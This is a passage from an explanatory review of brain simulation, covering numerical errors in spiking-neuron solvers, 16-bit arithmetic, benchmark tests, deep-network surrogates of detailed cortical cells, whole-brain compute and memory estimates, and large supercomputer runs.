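At 20 mV, Euler's method with 1 ms steps puts the spike only a quarter of a millisecond late, partly because two errors happen to offset each other. Its voltage rises too fast, reaching 14.99 mV at 27 ms instead of the true 14.82 mV. It would cross the 15 mV threshold at 27.03 ms, 0.7 ms early, but the method records spikes only at whole steps, which delays the spike until 28 ms. Exact integration gives the correct voltages, 14.82 mV at 27 ms and 15.07 mV at 28 ms. A straight line between them crosses 15 mV at 27.731 ms, compared with a true time of 27.726 ms.

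The errors add up when each interval starts from the last recorded spike. In one second, the neuron fires 36 times. The copy that resets on the 1 ms grid fires 35 times, and its 35th spike is 9.6 ms late. A copy that interpolates each spike time and restarts from that time fires 36 times, like the neuron, and its last spike is less than a quarter of a millisecond late.

A drive of 15.1 mV is only just enough to make the neuron fire. Adding 0.05 mV to this drive brings the spike forward by 8 ms, to 92.3 ms, while adding the same amount to a drive of 20 mV brings it forward by only 0.15 ms. The weak drive is more sensitive because the voltage is rising more slowly when it reaches the threshold. For a drive of D mV, the rate there is (D − 15)/20, which is 0.005 mV per ms for the weak drive and 0.25 mV per ms for the strong one. Far from the threshold, small voltage errors matter little, because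 the leak removes about 5 per cent of any error every millisecond. At the threshold, any remaining error changes the time of the spike and therefore of the reset, so the next interval starts with the same timing error.

A program that checks the voltage only at the end of each step can also miss a spike. For example, a burst of excitatory input may lift the voltage over the threshold for 0.05 ms before inhibition pulls it back. Krishnan, Porta Mana and colleagues (2018) point out in *Perfect Detection of Spikes in the Linear Sub-threshold Dynamics of Point Neurons* that the ordinary time-driven scheme and the hybrid scheme, which places its checks at incoming spikes, test for crossings only at the end of an interval. Also checking the voltage at its peak, as in Morrill and colleagues' method, catches these brief crossings.

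Because the methods differ so much in accuracy, comparing their speed at the same step length is misleading. Morrison and colleagues argue that computing time should be plotted against the error reached. In the example with a drive of 20 mV, Euler's method would need steps of about 0.007 ms, and so roughly 140 times as many of them, to match the interpolated result. Whether a time-driven or event-driven program is faster in such a comparison depends on the accuracy required and on how many spikes the network produces.

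### Errors in single runs and in averages

In a network, a late spike disturbs other neurons, whose late spikes then disturb others. Dou and colleagues analyse the extent of this effect when a program uses Euler steps and records spikes on the time grid. Their network has several layers and no feedback, and its neurons receive random noise through the synaptic current.

The error in a single run is the difference between the simulation and the exact solution under the same noise. If both produce the same number of spikes in every neuron, the mean-square error in the output is proportional to the step h, apart from factors that grow with the logarithm of 1/h. The typical error is therefore proportional to √h, which shrinks more slowly with h than the error in the spike times. If a spike arrives 0.1 ms late, the receiving neuron's current is wrong by the full strength of the synapse for 0.1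 ms and nearly right afterwards. So at a given moment, most runs have almost no error and a few have a large one, and the chance of a large one is proportional to the delay.

Slow threshold crossings cause the largest timing errors, but they are uncommon. In a noisy network, the rate of threshold crossings at a given speed is proportional to that speed, so the two effects largely cancel, leaving the logarithmic factor.

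Runs with too many or too few simulated spikes need separate treatment, because some spikes have no match to compare with. Dou and colleagues bound the probability of such a run, and the leading term of the bound also shrinks roughly as √h. The error in averages over many runs shrinks faster, in proportion to h. If these bounds describe the real errors well, making the steps 16 times shorter makes the error in averages 16 times smaller, but the typical error in a single run only about four times smaller.

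The proofs assume that voltages don't pile up just below the threshold and that two spikes rarely occur in the same step. For averages, they also assume that the averaged quantity doesn't jump when a neuron reaches the threshold and resets. A filtered firing rate meets this condition, but the raw number of spikes at the end of a run does not. The assumptions hold less well during synchronous bursts, because many neurons approach the threshold together and the constants in the bounds become large. For recurrent networks without noise, where no neuron crosses the threshold slowly, the error in a single run can grow exponentially, at a rate no higher than the Lyapunov exponent.

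Dou and colleagues illustrated the theory with a network of nine layers, each with 19 excitatory and 5 inhibitory neurons. They used steps from 1/32 to 1/512 of the membrane time constant (0.63 to 0.04 ms if the time constant is 20 ms). They treated a simulation with steps of 1/1024 as the exact solution and gave all the simulations the same noise. To measure the error in single runs, they compared all the voltages and currents at the end of the run. The error was larger for networks with more layers, as expected if timing errors pass from each layer to the next. To measure the error in averages, they used a smooth function of the last layer's mean voltage, mean current and recent spikes, with between 500 and 5,000 pairs of runs.

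Two features of this design make the errors look smaller than they are. First, the single-run measurement leaves out every run in which the spike histories didn't match, and a mismatch is the simulation's worst error. Second, the reference has errors of its own. If the error in an average is proportional to the step, comparing steps of 1/512 with steps of 1/1024 shows only half the error at 1/512.

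Dou and colleagues stress that a time step short enough for accurate firing rates may still distort measures of synchrony. On a coarse time grid, spikes that were close together become simultaneous. Long steps can also affect learning rules. Many of these rules strengthen a synapse if its signal arrives just before the receiving neuron fires, and weaken it if the signal arrives just after. If both events fall in the same step, the program's order of operations determines whether the synapse strengthens or weakens.

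### The cortical microcircuit benchmark

The most widely used test of simulators on a realistic scale is a model that Tobias Potjans and Markus Diesmann published in 2014. It represents the cortical tissue under one square millimetre of surface with 77,169 LIF neurons and about 300 million synapses. The neurons form eight populations, one excitatory and one inhibitory in each of four layers. Senk, Kurth and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive community race*, review how the model became a standard benchmark for many kinds of computer.

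SpiNNaker, a machine with many small processors, was built to run networks in real time with steps of 1 ms. Van Albada, Rowley and colleagues (2018) compared it with NEST in *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker* and found that the benchmark model needed steps of 0.1 ms to give accurate results. At that resolution, SpiNNaker at first ran 20 times slower than real time. As a control, they ran a version of NEST that places spikes between grid points. The network produces about 247 spikes per millisecond, so a 1 ms grid would treat them all as simultaneous, while a 0.1 ms grid leaves groups of about 25.

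A fast simulator proves little if it gets the activity wrong, so Senk and colleagues recommend a fixed test of accuracy. The user discards the first half-second, simulates 15 minutes of activity with each of ten random seeds, and compares the results with those of a trusted simulator. A seed is the number that determines all the random choices in a run, including which neurons are connected. The comparison covers the distributions of three statistics:

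- the firing rate of each neuron
- the coefficient of variation of the intervals between its spikes, which measures how irregularly it fires
- the correlation between the spike counts of pairs of neurons in short time windows

Schöfmann and colleagues applied these tests to their own simulator, which runs the model 22.7 times faster than real time on four IPUs. These are Graphcore chips designed for machine learning, in which each core has its own fast memory. They compared one 15-minute run with one run of NEST, using 200 neurons per population and 2 ms windows for the correlations. The simulator normally stores synaptic strengths in 32 bits, but they also tested 16-bit strengths with stochastic rounding. This method rounds a number up or down at random, with probabilities that make the average error zero, so a value a quarter of the way from one storable number to the next goes up one time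 in four.

Both versions passed the test. Storing synaptic strengths in 16 bits instead of 32 cut the memory for each synapse from 7 bytes to 5, with the delay and the target's address taking up the other 3 bytes. The simulation did not run faster, because the chip handles data in units of at least 32 bits and the extra rearranging cancelled the gain. The main results therefore use 32-bit strengths.

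This is good evidence that 16-bit strengths preserve the usual statistics, but the test was not a demanding one. Dasbach, Tetzlaff and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamical Characteristics of Recurrent Neuronal Networks*, had already studied networks of this kind with low-resolution synaptic strengths. According to Senk and colleagues, that work showed that the correlations stay the same even if every synapse in a group takes the group's average strength. If removing all the differences within a group doesn't change the correlations, they could hardly reveal a rounding error of at most about 0.1 per cent. The statistics are similarly insensitive to whether the network's background input is random spikes or a constant current. A theory that describes only the average activity of each population can also predict the rates and correlations.

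The comparison with NEST also couldn't reveal errors in single runs, because the two simulators used different random connections. Each simulator was run only once, so it is unclear how much two NEST runs with different seeds would differ. Schöfmann and colleagues report a numerical distance from NEST only for the 32-bit version, which leaves the overlap of the plotted curves as the evidence for the 16-bit version. The benchmark fixes the time step at 0.1 ms, so the comparison can't show how much accuracy is lost at that step. It also doesn't test rounding in learning rules, because the model's synapses don't learn.

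### Neurons in 16-bit arithmetic

Rounding the voltages is riskier than rounding the synaptic strengths, because a program updates the voltages at every step. *SPARK* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) describes a simulator that uses 16-bit numbers by default, including for voltages, and solves most equations with Euler's method. It is meant for networks that learn while they interact with an environment, where speed matters more than fidelity. In such tasks it ran about 5 to 350 times faster than an uninterrupted run of Brian2, an established neuroscience simulator, depending on how often the network exchanged data with its environment.

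To test Spark's accuracy, Franco and Gershenson simulated single neurons in Spark and in Brian2, which used 32-bit numbers and the best available solver. They simulated a leaky integrate-and-fire (LIF) neuron and a more complex integrate-and-fire neuron that adapts to its input, both with 0.1 ms steps, and a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron with 0.05 ms steps. They gave each neuron a fluctuating current for one second and repeated this 100 times.

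Franco and Gershenson measured the disagreement between the spike trains with the ISI-distance, which compares the lengths of the intervals between spikes, and the SPIKE-distance, which compares the times of the spikes. Both distances clustered near zero, and they judged this against the distances between shuffled spike trains. When one simulator produced a spike that the other lacked, the spike trains soon matched again, though Franco and Gershenson based this only on inspecting the voltage traces.

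Using both measures was sensible. In the earlier example, the neuron that fires every 28 ms instead of every 27.73 ms has an ISI-distance of only about 1 per cent from the original, even though its spikes are a third of an interval late after one second. The SPIKE-distance would detect that delay.

The fluctuating current, however, made the test easier. Real neurons in Mainen and Sejnowski's experiments also spiked most reliably under this kind of input, because the voltage usually crosses the threshold quickly. A weak, steady drive is much harder to simulate in 16-bit arithmetic. Suppose a program simulates the LIF neuron from the table in FP16 with Euler steps of 0.1 ms and a drive of 15.1 mV. Between 8 and 16, neighbouring FP16 numbers are 0.0078 apart, so rounding erases any change smaller than 0.0039 mV. The voltage therefore stops at about 14.3 mV, and the neuron never spikes. Shorter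 steps make this worse because each change is smaller, whereas with 1 ms steps the same neuron does spike.

The choice of units also affects rounding. If the program stores the threshold as −50 mV instead of 15 mV above rest, neighbouring numbers are four times further apart, and the neuron needs a steady drive of about 18.1 mV to fire. Franco and Gershenson warn that 16-bit programs need suitable number ranges and a careful order of operations, and Spark lets users calculate sensitive parts in 32 bits. Their test can't separate the effect of the number format from that of the solver, since Spark and Brian2 differ in both. It also leaves out networks, where an extra spike can affect other neurons.

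### When rounding delays a signal

Rounding can also distort simulations without spikes. Researchers have turned predictive coding, a theory of the cortex, into a method for training artificial networks. Each layer predicts the activity of the next, and the activities then shift gradually to reduce the prediction errors. An analogue circuit could do this by settling into equilibrium, but no such hardware exists yet, so researchers simulate the process in small steps. Goemaere, Oliviers and colleagues (2026) asked in *ePC* why these simulations work badly in deep networks.

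At the start, only the output layer has an error, and the correction travels back one layer per step. In each layer it shrinks by a factor λ, the step size, which is usually between 0.01 and 0.1. After k layers, the first correction is about λ to the power of k times its original size, so with λ = 0.1 it has shrunk to 10⁻⁸ after eight layers. If a unit's activity is around 1, adding so small a number in FP32 leaves it unchanged. The layer starts to change only once the error in the layer above has grown large enough for the correction to survive rounding. In a simulated network of 20 layers, the correction advanced in sudden jumps, with longer and longer pauses between them.

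Goemaere and colleagues repeated the simulation in FP64, where the same calculation puts the limit at 16 layers instead of eight. The jumps appeared later and were less pronounced. They then used a formula that approximates the early course of the corrections with almost unlimited precision. The jumps vanished, but the deepest layers still responded very slowly because of the small step. The comparison used one untrained network and one input image, so it shows how the problem arises but not how often it matters.

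Their remedy was to change the equations the computer solves. The new version, ePC, treats the prediction errors as the main variables and sends the correction from the output to every layer at once. It provably reaches the same equilibrium, and does so up to a thousand times faster in deep networks. But it follows a different path to that equilibrium, so it can't show how an analogue circuit would behave along the way. The older simulation follows the circuit's local rules, but its pauses could still mislead a researcher into blaming predictive coding for a problem caused by FP32.

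## How much detail and computing a simulated neuron needs

Accurate arithmetic only guarantees a faithful solution to the equations the modeller has chosen. Those equations may treat a neuron as a single point with one voltage, or as hundreds of connected pieces, each with a dozen kinds of ion channel. The detailed version takes nearly 100,000 times as much computing, and researchers disagree about how much of that detail a useful copy needs.

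### Points, compartments and surrogates

A point neuron has no shape, so all its input arrives in one place. Of the common kinds, the LIF neuron needs the least computation. Each step of the exact integration rule for its voltage and synaptic current takes three multiplications, one addition and one comparison with the threshold, so steps of 0.1 ms take 50,000 operations per simulated second. Each incoming spike requires one more addition, and a neuron in the cortical microcircuit benchmark receives about 12,400 spikes per second, which brings the total to about 62,000 operations.

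*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) draws on a comparison of neuron models by Eugene Izhikevich, who found that the simple integrate-and-fire neuron can't reproduce some common behaviour of real cells, such as firing that slows down under steady input. Izhikevich's own point neuron can, and it needs about 13 operations per 1 ms step, or 13,000 per second. A Hodgkin-Huxley neuron needs about 120 operations per 0.1 ms step, or 1.2 million per second.

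A compartmental model gives the neuron back its shape. The modeller cuts the dendrites into short cylinders, each with its own voltage, and writes an equation for each cylinder j:

C dVⱼ/dt = Σₖ gⱼₖ (Vₖ − Vⱼ) − (ion channel currents) − (synaptic currents)

The sum is the current that flows in from the neighbouring cylinders k, and gⱼₖ measures how easily it flows. In such a model, an input at the tip of a dendrite produces a slower, broader signal at the cell body than a nearby input does.

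A well-known example, published by Hay and colleagues in 2011, represents a large pyramidal cell in layer 5 of the rat's cortex with 639 compartments and 12 kinds of ion channel. If each compartment took as many operations as a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron, the cell would need about 770 million operations per simulated second. Hodgkin and Huxley's model has only two kinds of voltage-dependent channel, so scaling up to 12 kinds gives roughly 5 billion.

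The third option is a surrogate, a network trained to imitate the detailed model's output. David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London built one for Hay's cell in a 2021 study (also the first chapter of Beniaguev's 2023 doctoral thesis, *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers*). Carlsmith estimates that the surrogate performs about 20 billion operations per simulated second.

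| Model | What it keeps | What it drops | Operations per simulated second |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIF neuron, 0.1 ms steps | Summing, leak, threshold and reset | Dendrites, ion channels, spike shape | About 60,000 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley point neuron, 0.1 ms steps | Spike-producing ion channels | Dendrites | 1.2 million |
| Hay's 639-compartment cell, 0.1 ms steps | Dendrites with local voltages and 12 kinds of channel | Most of the cell's chemistry | About 5 billion |
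| Surrogate of Hay's cell, 1 ms steps | Spikes and voltage at the cell body | Voltages and currents in the dendrites | About 20 billion |

On these figures, the surrogate does more arithmetic than the model it replaces, even though Beniaguev and colleagues found it about 2,000 times faster and describe it as several orders of magnitude less demanding. Carlsmith used the speed-up to estimate that Hay's model needs 10¹³ operations per second, but warned that the estimate was very loose. The ratio of running times can differ from the ratio of operations. The surrogate ran on graphics chips, which are built to do large matrix multiplications in parallel. Beniaguev and colleagues attribute the speed-up partly to this hardware and partly to the network computing only what matters for the output. They did not compare the two methods systematically across hardware and software.

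A surrogate also has no dendritic voltages. Some theories of learning hold that a synapse changes strength according to the calcium level around it, which depends on the voltage in that part of the dendrite. A simulation made of surrogates could not apply such a rule without a separate model of the dendrites. In the terms of Zanichelli and colleagues, it might emulate the spikes sent between cells but would only simulate what happens inside each cell.

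### Training a network to imitate a cortical cell

Beniaguev and colleagues first tried their method on a LIF neuron with 100 synapses. A network with a single hidden unit predicted its spikes almost perfectly. The network's learned weights had the exponential shape of the neuron's leak, which gives the time constant. The method can therefore find a simple answer when one exists.

For Hay's cell, they placed one excitatory and one inhibitory synapse on each compartment, or 1,278 in all. They activated the synapses at random, at rates that varied over periods of 10 ms to 1 second. The highest input rates were equivalent to 8,000 excitatory synapses each receiving one spike per second and 2,000 inhibitory synapses each receiving four. They simulated more than 200 hours of activity, and the cell fired about once per second on average.

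The surrogate's input is a table of zeros and ones showing which synapses received a spike in each of the last 153 ms. It returns the probability of an output spike in the current millisecond and the voltage at the cell body. Fully connected networks, in which every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer, fit poorly. A seven-layer temporal convolutional network worked. It applies the same learned filters, 128 per layer, at every moment in time.

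On inputs it had not seen in training, the surrogate's typical voltage error was 0.71 mV, and it accounted for 94.6 per cent of the variance in the voltage. Its spike predictions had an area under the ROC curve of 0.9911. This is the chance that the surrogate assigns a higher spike probability to a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike than to one without, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect result would be 1.

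The spike score makes the network seem more accurate than it is, because spikes are rare, with only about one per second on average. Beniaguev and colleagues set the threshold for declaring a spike so that 0.2 per cent of the milliseconds without a spike would trigger a false alarm, which amounts to two false spikes for each real one. They point out that a spike predicted 1 ms too early counts as both a miss and a false alarm, so many of these errors may be slight shifts in time. Although the best seven-layer network works in 1 ms steps, its predicted spikes were spread around the real ones with a standard deviation of about 3 ms. Noise blurred spike times by a similar amount in the hippocampal neuron model described earlier.

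### What the NMDA receptors add

Excitatory synapses in the cortex use two main kinds of receptor. AMPA receptors open briefly whenever transmitter arrives. NMDA receptors need transmitter too, but they pass little current unless the local voltage is already raised, and their current lasts for tens of milliseconds. The effect of an input through an NMDA receptor therefore depends on recent activity at neighbouring synapses.

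Beniaguev and colleagues removed the NMDA receptors from the model and raised the input rates so that the cell still fired once per second. For this simplified cell, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units and only 43 ms of input history scored 0.9913 on spike prediction, with a voltage error of 0.58 mV. On the full cell, the best network with one hidden layer scored only 0.9769. It misranked about 2.3 per cent of pairs, compared with 0.9 per cent for the simplified cell.

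To check that the result did not depend on one network design, the researchers trained 137 networks of different depths, widths and histories and counted a score of 0.9910 as a good fit. For the cell with NMDA receptors, only networks with five to eight layers reached that score. The exact numbers depended on the cutoff, but the gap between the cell with and without NMDA receptors did not. The researchers treat the depth as an upper bound, since a wider search might find a smaller network.

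The shallow network, however, needs only somewhat less computing than the seven-layer one. It multiplies 43 ms of input from 1,278 synapses by weights for 128 units, which takes about 7 million multiplications per simulated millisecond. Carlsmith's estimate for the seven-layer network is about 10 million, more than half of them in the first layer. The amount of computing depends mainly on the number of synapses and the length of the input history, and less on depth, which measures how intricately the inputs interact.

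### Unfamiliar inputs and later surrogates

A trained network may fail on inputs unlike its training data. Beniaguev and colleagues tested this, without training the networks further, by confining the input to small parts of the dendritic tree. In half of the simulations they also synchronised the synapses with a rhythm, and in half they removed inhibition.

| Layers | Spike score, familiar inputs | Spike score, unfamiliar inputs | Voltage variance explained, familiar inputs | Voltage variance explained, unfamiliar inputs |
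|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.979 | 0.879 | 91.9% | 56.7% |
| 3 | 0.989 | 0.969 | 94.4% | 87.4% |
| 7 | 0.992 | 0.981 | 95.3% | 94.2% |

On familiar inputs, the one-layer network performed only slightly worse than the seven-layer one, but on unfamiliar inputs it failed badly. Testing on inputs that resemble the training data therefore doesn't show whether a network has captured the cell's workings or only its average behaviour. Even the seven-layer network misranked about twice as many pairs on unfamiliar inputs as on familiar ones. All the unfamiliar inputs were artificial, whereas a cell in a living animal receives patterns shaped by learning and by the outside world.

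A smaller test used a network with four hidden units, trained on random input, to imitate a single dendritic branch with nine synapses. When the synapses were activated one after another in various orders, the network's predictions of the peak voltage had a correlation of 0.99 with the detailed model's, although the training input had almost certainly never included such regular sequences.

*Ultrafast simulation of large-scale neocortical microcircuitry with biophysically realistic neurons* (Oláh, Pedersen and Rowan, 2022) later compared five surrogate designs, from a simple linear network to a much larger one that combined convolutions with a form of memory. It included the simple designs because even these can explain most of the variance in a neuron's voltage between spikes. Explaining a high percentage of that variance is therefore weak evidence that a surrogate has learned the dendrites'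 more complicated behaviour. *A faster way to model neuronal circuitry* (Davison and Appukuttan, 2022) presents such surrogates as a way to make large networks of individual neurons practical to simulate. Coarse models, in which one equation stands for hundreds of thousands of neurons, already run on an ordinary desktop computer.

Greater precision in time takes much more computation. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* describes a four-layer surrogate trained with time steps of 0.2 ms. It has 31 million weights, compared with 9.2 million in Beniaguev and colleagues' seven-layer network, mainly because of the finer steps. If it uses every weight once per step, it performs about 310 billion operations per simulated second, 15 times as many as their network. Steps one-fifth as long require five times as many evaluations, and each filter needs five times as many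 weights to cover the same history.

Training a surrogate also takes computing time. Beniaguev and colleagues trained each network for 2 to 14 days, and the whole study used about 3.4 years of computing on a single graphics chip. One surrogate can serve for any number of identical cells, but neurons differ in shape and in their channels. To capture those differences, a modeller has to train many surrogates or give one network extra inputs that describe each cell.

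### From a detailed model to a living cell

The surrogate was trained to match another model, Hay's equations, so its 0.71 mV error measures its distance from those equations, not from a living cell. If the equations were typically off by 3 mV for some class of inputs, the surrogate would be off by about 2.3 to 3.7 mV, and further training on the equations could not fix that. The surrogate would also leave out whatever the equations leave out, which may include graded signals in the axon.

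According to Carlsmith, the neuroscientist Erik De Schutter thinks there is no reliable way to measure how a neuron responds to a specified pattern of input across its dendrites. Experimenters can activate individual spines one after another in a slice of tissue, but a cortical neuron has thousands of spines. Without a reliable method, nobody can directly measure how far a simulated neuron's response to such a pattern is from a real neuron's.

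Most tests on living cells instead inject current into the cell body. Simple models do well in these tests. According to a 2012 review that Carlsmith cites, they predict 60 to 82 per cent of the predictable spikes in pyramidal cells. But current injected into the cell body bypasses the dendrites, so these tests can't show whether a model needs to include them.

### Whether the dendrites need billions of operations

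How complicated a neuron looks depends on what the copy has to match. In 2003 Panayiota Poirazi and Bartlett Mel showed that a two-layer network could predict the output of a detailed pyramidal cell model, explaining 94 per cent of the variance, compared with 82 per cent for a one-layer network. The review *Dendrites and Efficiency* notes that studies of this kind predicted the average firing rate. Beniaguev and colleagues needed seven layers because they predicted the timing of each spike to the millisecond.

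Carlsmith also relays an argument from Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to the foundation that commissioned the report, that dendrites can't add much to the computation a neuron needs. A dendrite is a branching tree, and many of its computations amount to summing a group of inputs at a junction and applying a nonlinear function to the sum. A tree with 1,000 inputs can't have more than 1,000 of these junctions. If an addition takes one operation and a nonlinear function takes ten, a point neuron with 1,000 inputs needs 1,010 operations per time step. Dividing the inputs among ten branches raises this to 1,120, and even the maximum number of junctions requires only about eleven times as many operations as the point neuron.

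With steps of 1 ms, the ten-branch neuron needs 1.1 million operations per second, about 18,000 times fewer than the surrogate. The argument's weak point is its assumption that each junction is simple and that signals flow only towards the cell body. Earlier input affects NMDA currents for tens of milliseconds, and spikes can travel back up the dendrites. Some of the experts Carlsmith consulted found the argument persuasive, and one was sceptical.

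The amount of computing the surrogate needs also doesn't prove that neurons are powerful computers. Predicting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, even though a hurricane can't do a supercomputer's work. Beniaguev and colleagues propose testing the idea directly by finding out whether a single cell can be taught a task such as recognising handwritten digits.

### Estimates for a whole brain

To forecast AI development, Carlsmith asked how much computing would be enough to do the tasks a human brain can do. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap asked how much it would take to emulate the brain itself. Their estimates, some of which Carlsmith summarises, vary enormously.

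| Level of detail | Operations per second for a human brain | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|
| One operation for each spike that reaches a synapse | 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ | Carlsmith |
| Network of cell populations with continuous activity | 10¹⁵ | Sandberg and Bostrom |
| Izhikevich's point neurons | 10¹⁵ | Carlsmith |
| Hodgkin-Huxley point neurons | 10¹⁷ | Carlsmith |
| Spiking network | 10¹⁸ | Sandberg and Bostrom |
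| Beniaguev and colleagues' surrogates | 10²¹ | Carlsmith |
| Metabolome (the small molecules in cells) | 10²⁵ | Sandberg and Bostrom |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ | Sandberg and Bostrom |

Most of the spread comes from the choice of what to simulate, but a large part comes from how one counts operations. Carlsmith counts events. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ events per second. At 1 to 100 operations per event, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. Sandberg and Bostrom generally count time steps. A spiking network with 10¹⁵ synapses, 1,000 steps per second and 10 operations per step needs 10¹⁹ operations per second, though Carlsmith notes that their published figure of 10¹⁸ doesn't seem to fit their own method. For the same 10¹⁵ synapses, counting events gives a total 10,000 times lower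 if each synapse receives 1 spike per second and each event takes 1 operation. A factor of 1,000 comes from updating synapses that have received no spike, and a factor of 10 from the number of operations per update.

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second would be enough to match the brain's performance on tasks, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ are needed below 10 per cent. In an informal poll at the workshop that led to the roadmap, participants mostly expected an emulation to need a level of detail between a spiking network and the metabolome, which would take 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ operations per second. Carlsmith warns that the attendees were probably not a representative group. The two ranges are compatible because a machine can perform a task as well as a brain without working like one.

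A physical limit gives a check on the highest estimates. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, and the brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 10²² bits per second. A simulation that needs 10⁴³ operations per second is therefore mostly reproducing the physics of molecules, in more detail than the brain could use to process information. Carlsmith finds this argument persuasive but not conclusive.

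### Memory

Zanichelli and colleagues shift the question from arithmetic to hardware. They conclude that for simulations on the scale of a mammal's brain, the main bottlenecks are now the capacity of memory and the speed of the links between processors. The sum for a network the size of the human cortex shows why. With 100 trillion connections at 8 bytes each, it needs

100 × 10¹² × 8 bytes = 800 × 10¹² bytes = 800 terabytes

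An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so the connections alone would fill 10,000 chips. Even at 67 trillion operations per second each, far below their peak speed in 16-bit formats, those chips could perform 6.7 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. Simulating 20 billion LIF neurons in real time with steps of 0.1 ms takes about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and adding incoming spikes, at 3.2 per synapse per second, brings the total to 1.3 × 10¹⁵. Although their memory would be full, the chips would have about 500 times the arithmetic speed needed for the simulation.

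Storing the strengths less precisely saves only a little memory. At the 4.7 bits that Bartol and colleagues estimated for a synapse, 100 trillion strengths take up 59 terabytes. But the program must also store where each connection leads, and identifying one neuron among 20 billion takes 35 bits. Programs shorten these addresses by grouping connections according to the processor that holds the target, as Schöfmann and colleagues do, but most of the memory is still used to store the wiring.

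A simulation can also save memory by regenerating its connections instead of storing them. Carlsmith describes one by Izhikevich that would have needed 10,000 terabytes for its synapses and instead regenerated the wiring at every time step. This works if the wiring follows a rule, such as a random draw from a fixed seed, but not if it was measured in a real brain, where it follows no short rule. It also can't work for synapses that learn, since the program has to store each change.

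### Runs at the scale of the cortex

Researchers have simulated networks with as many neurons as large parts of the human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a simulation of the human cerebellum, which contains most of the brain's neurons, on Japan's K supercomputer. The model had 68 billion LIF neurons and 5.4 trillion synapses and ran 578 times slower than real time. Its developers compared resting firing rates with experimental data and tested a reflex that moves the eyes to follow a moving scene. The main output cells fired 50 to 80 times per second, within the range of 20 to 100 found in various animals, but that range is so wide that many wrong models would also fall within it.

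The speed of that run shows that only a small part of the supercomputer's capacity went to solving the equations. K could perform 11.3 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, so in 578 seconds it had about 96 million available for each neuron. Even 100 operations per 0.1 ms step would use only 1 million of them per simulated second. Most of the rest presumably went unused while processors waited for data from memory or from other processors.

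The largest detailed simulation of a mammal's cortex covers the whole mouse cortex. The University of Electro-Communications (2025) in Tokyo and the Allen Institute in Seattle announced it in November 2025. It ran on the Fugaku supercomputer and has almost 10 million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* names the underlying paper, by Kuriyama and colleagues, whose title gives 9 million neurons. Each neuron is modeled as a tree of compartments. Simulating one second of activity took about 32 seconds, according to a blog post by Liarokapis (2025), *Simulation of How Brain Works*.

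Fugaku can perform more than 400 quadrillion operations per second, according to GeekWire. If the run used the whole machine, each neuron had about 1.3 × 10¹² operations available per simulated second, around 250 times the rough count for Hay's cell. At the same rate, simulating 86 billion neurons in real time would need about 10²³ operations per second, the capacity of 280,000 Fugakus. That is 100 times Carlsmith's figure for surrogates, although the simulated neurons are probably no more detailed than Hay's. Estimates that count only arithmetic may therefore be far too low for existing machines.

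The team built the model from the Allen Institute's databases of cell types and connections. Zanichelli and colleagues note that nobody has mapped every synapse in a mouse brain, so the model's 26 billion synapses can't be copies of those in a particular mouse. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute called the run a technical milestone. The University of Electro-Communications hopes to use the model to watch damage from Alzheimer's disease or epilepsy spread through the network. That would require evidence that the simulated activity resembles a mouse's, and the number of neurons and the speed can't provide it.

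The largest network by number of connections is simpler. In late 2025 Markus Diesmann's group at the Jülich Research Centre showed that a spiking network with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, as many as in the human cerebral cortex, could run on the German supercomputer JUPITER. This was a scaling test, which shows that a machine can store a network and step it through time. The planned simulation of the cortex had not yet started, so there was no activity to compare with a brain's. Diesmann argues in Futurism's *Computer Brain* that size itself matters because large networks can do things that small ones can't.

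Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex objected that a simulation the size of a brain is not a simulation of the brain, saying, "We can't actually build brains." The available data support this objection. The largest piece of human brain tissue that researchers have imaged finely enough to see its synapses is about one cubic millimetre, Zanichelli and colleagues report. Software found about 150 million synapses in it, and when the data came out, experts had checked the reconstruction of only 104 cells. A network of 100 trillion connections has more than 600,000 times as many synapses as that sample, and the modellers have to fill in the rest from averages and rules.

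## How well digital models of brain circuits match recordings

A network model with hundreds of compartments per neuron may behave unlike living tissue even when a supercomputer solves its equations almost exactly. Many of the parameters are unknown, and some mechanisms may be missing. Researchers therefore compare the activity of models with recordings from animals, and have done so most thoroughly for the fruit fly, the larval zebrafish and the mouse.

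### Two ways to build a model of a circuit

One design starts from a connectome, a map of the neurons and synapses in a piece of tissue, traced from electron microscope images. The connectome gives the number of synapses between any two neurons, but not the strength of each synapse, the time constants of the neurons or their activity at rest. The modeller has to take these values from other experiments or adjust them until the network can perform some task.

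In the other design, the modeller trains an artificial network on recorded activity to predict what each neuron did, given what the animal saw or what the neurons did a moment earlier. The network's parts need not correspond to anything in the brain. In Zanichelli and colleagues' terms, such a network simulates the circuit, whereas a connectome model is a step towards emulating it, because each of its simulated neurons stands for a real one.

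The zebrafish and mouse recordings described below come from calcium imaging, which is too slow to check a model's spike times. The fish data have one reading every 0.914 seconds, so they can't show changes faster than about 0.55 Hz. The mouse data have 6.3 to 6.9 readings a second, which gives a limit of about 3 Hz.

### A fly brain built from its wiring

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the connectome of an adult fruit fly's central brain into a network of 127,400 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. The neurons differ only in their connections. Each rests at −52 mV, spikes at −45 mV and has a time constant of 20 ms. A spike sends the receiving neuron an input proportional to the number of synapses between the two cells, and this input decays with a time constant of 5 ms. The input excites or inhibits depending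 on the transmitter the sending neuron probably uses.

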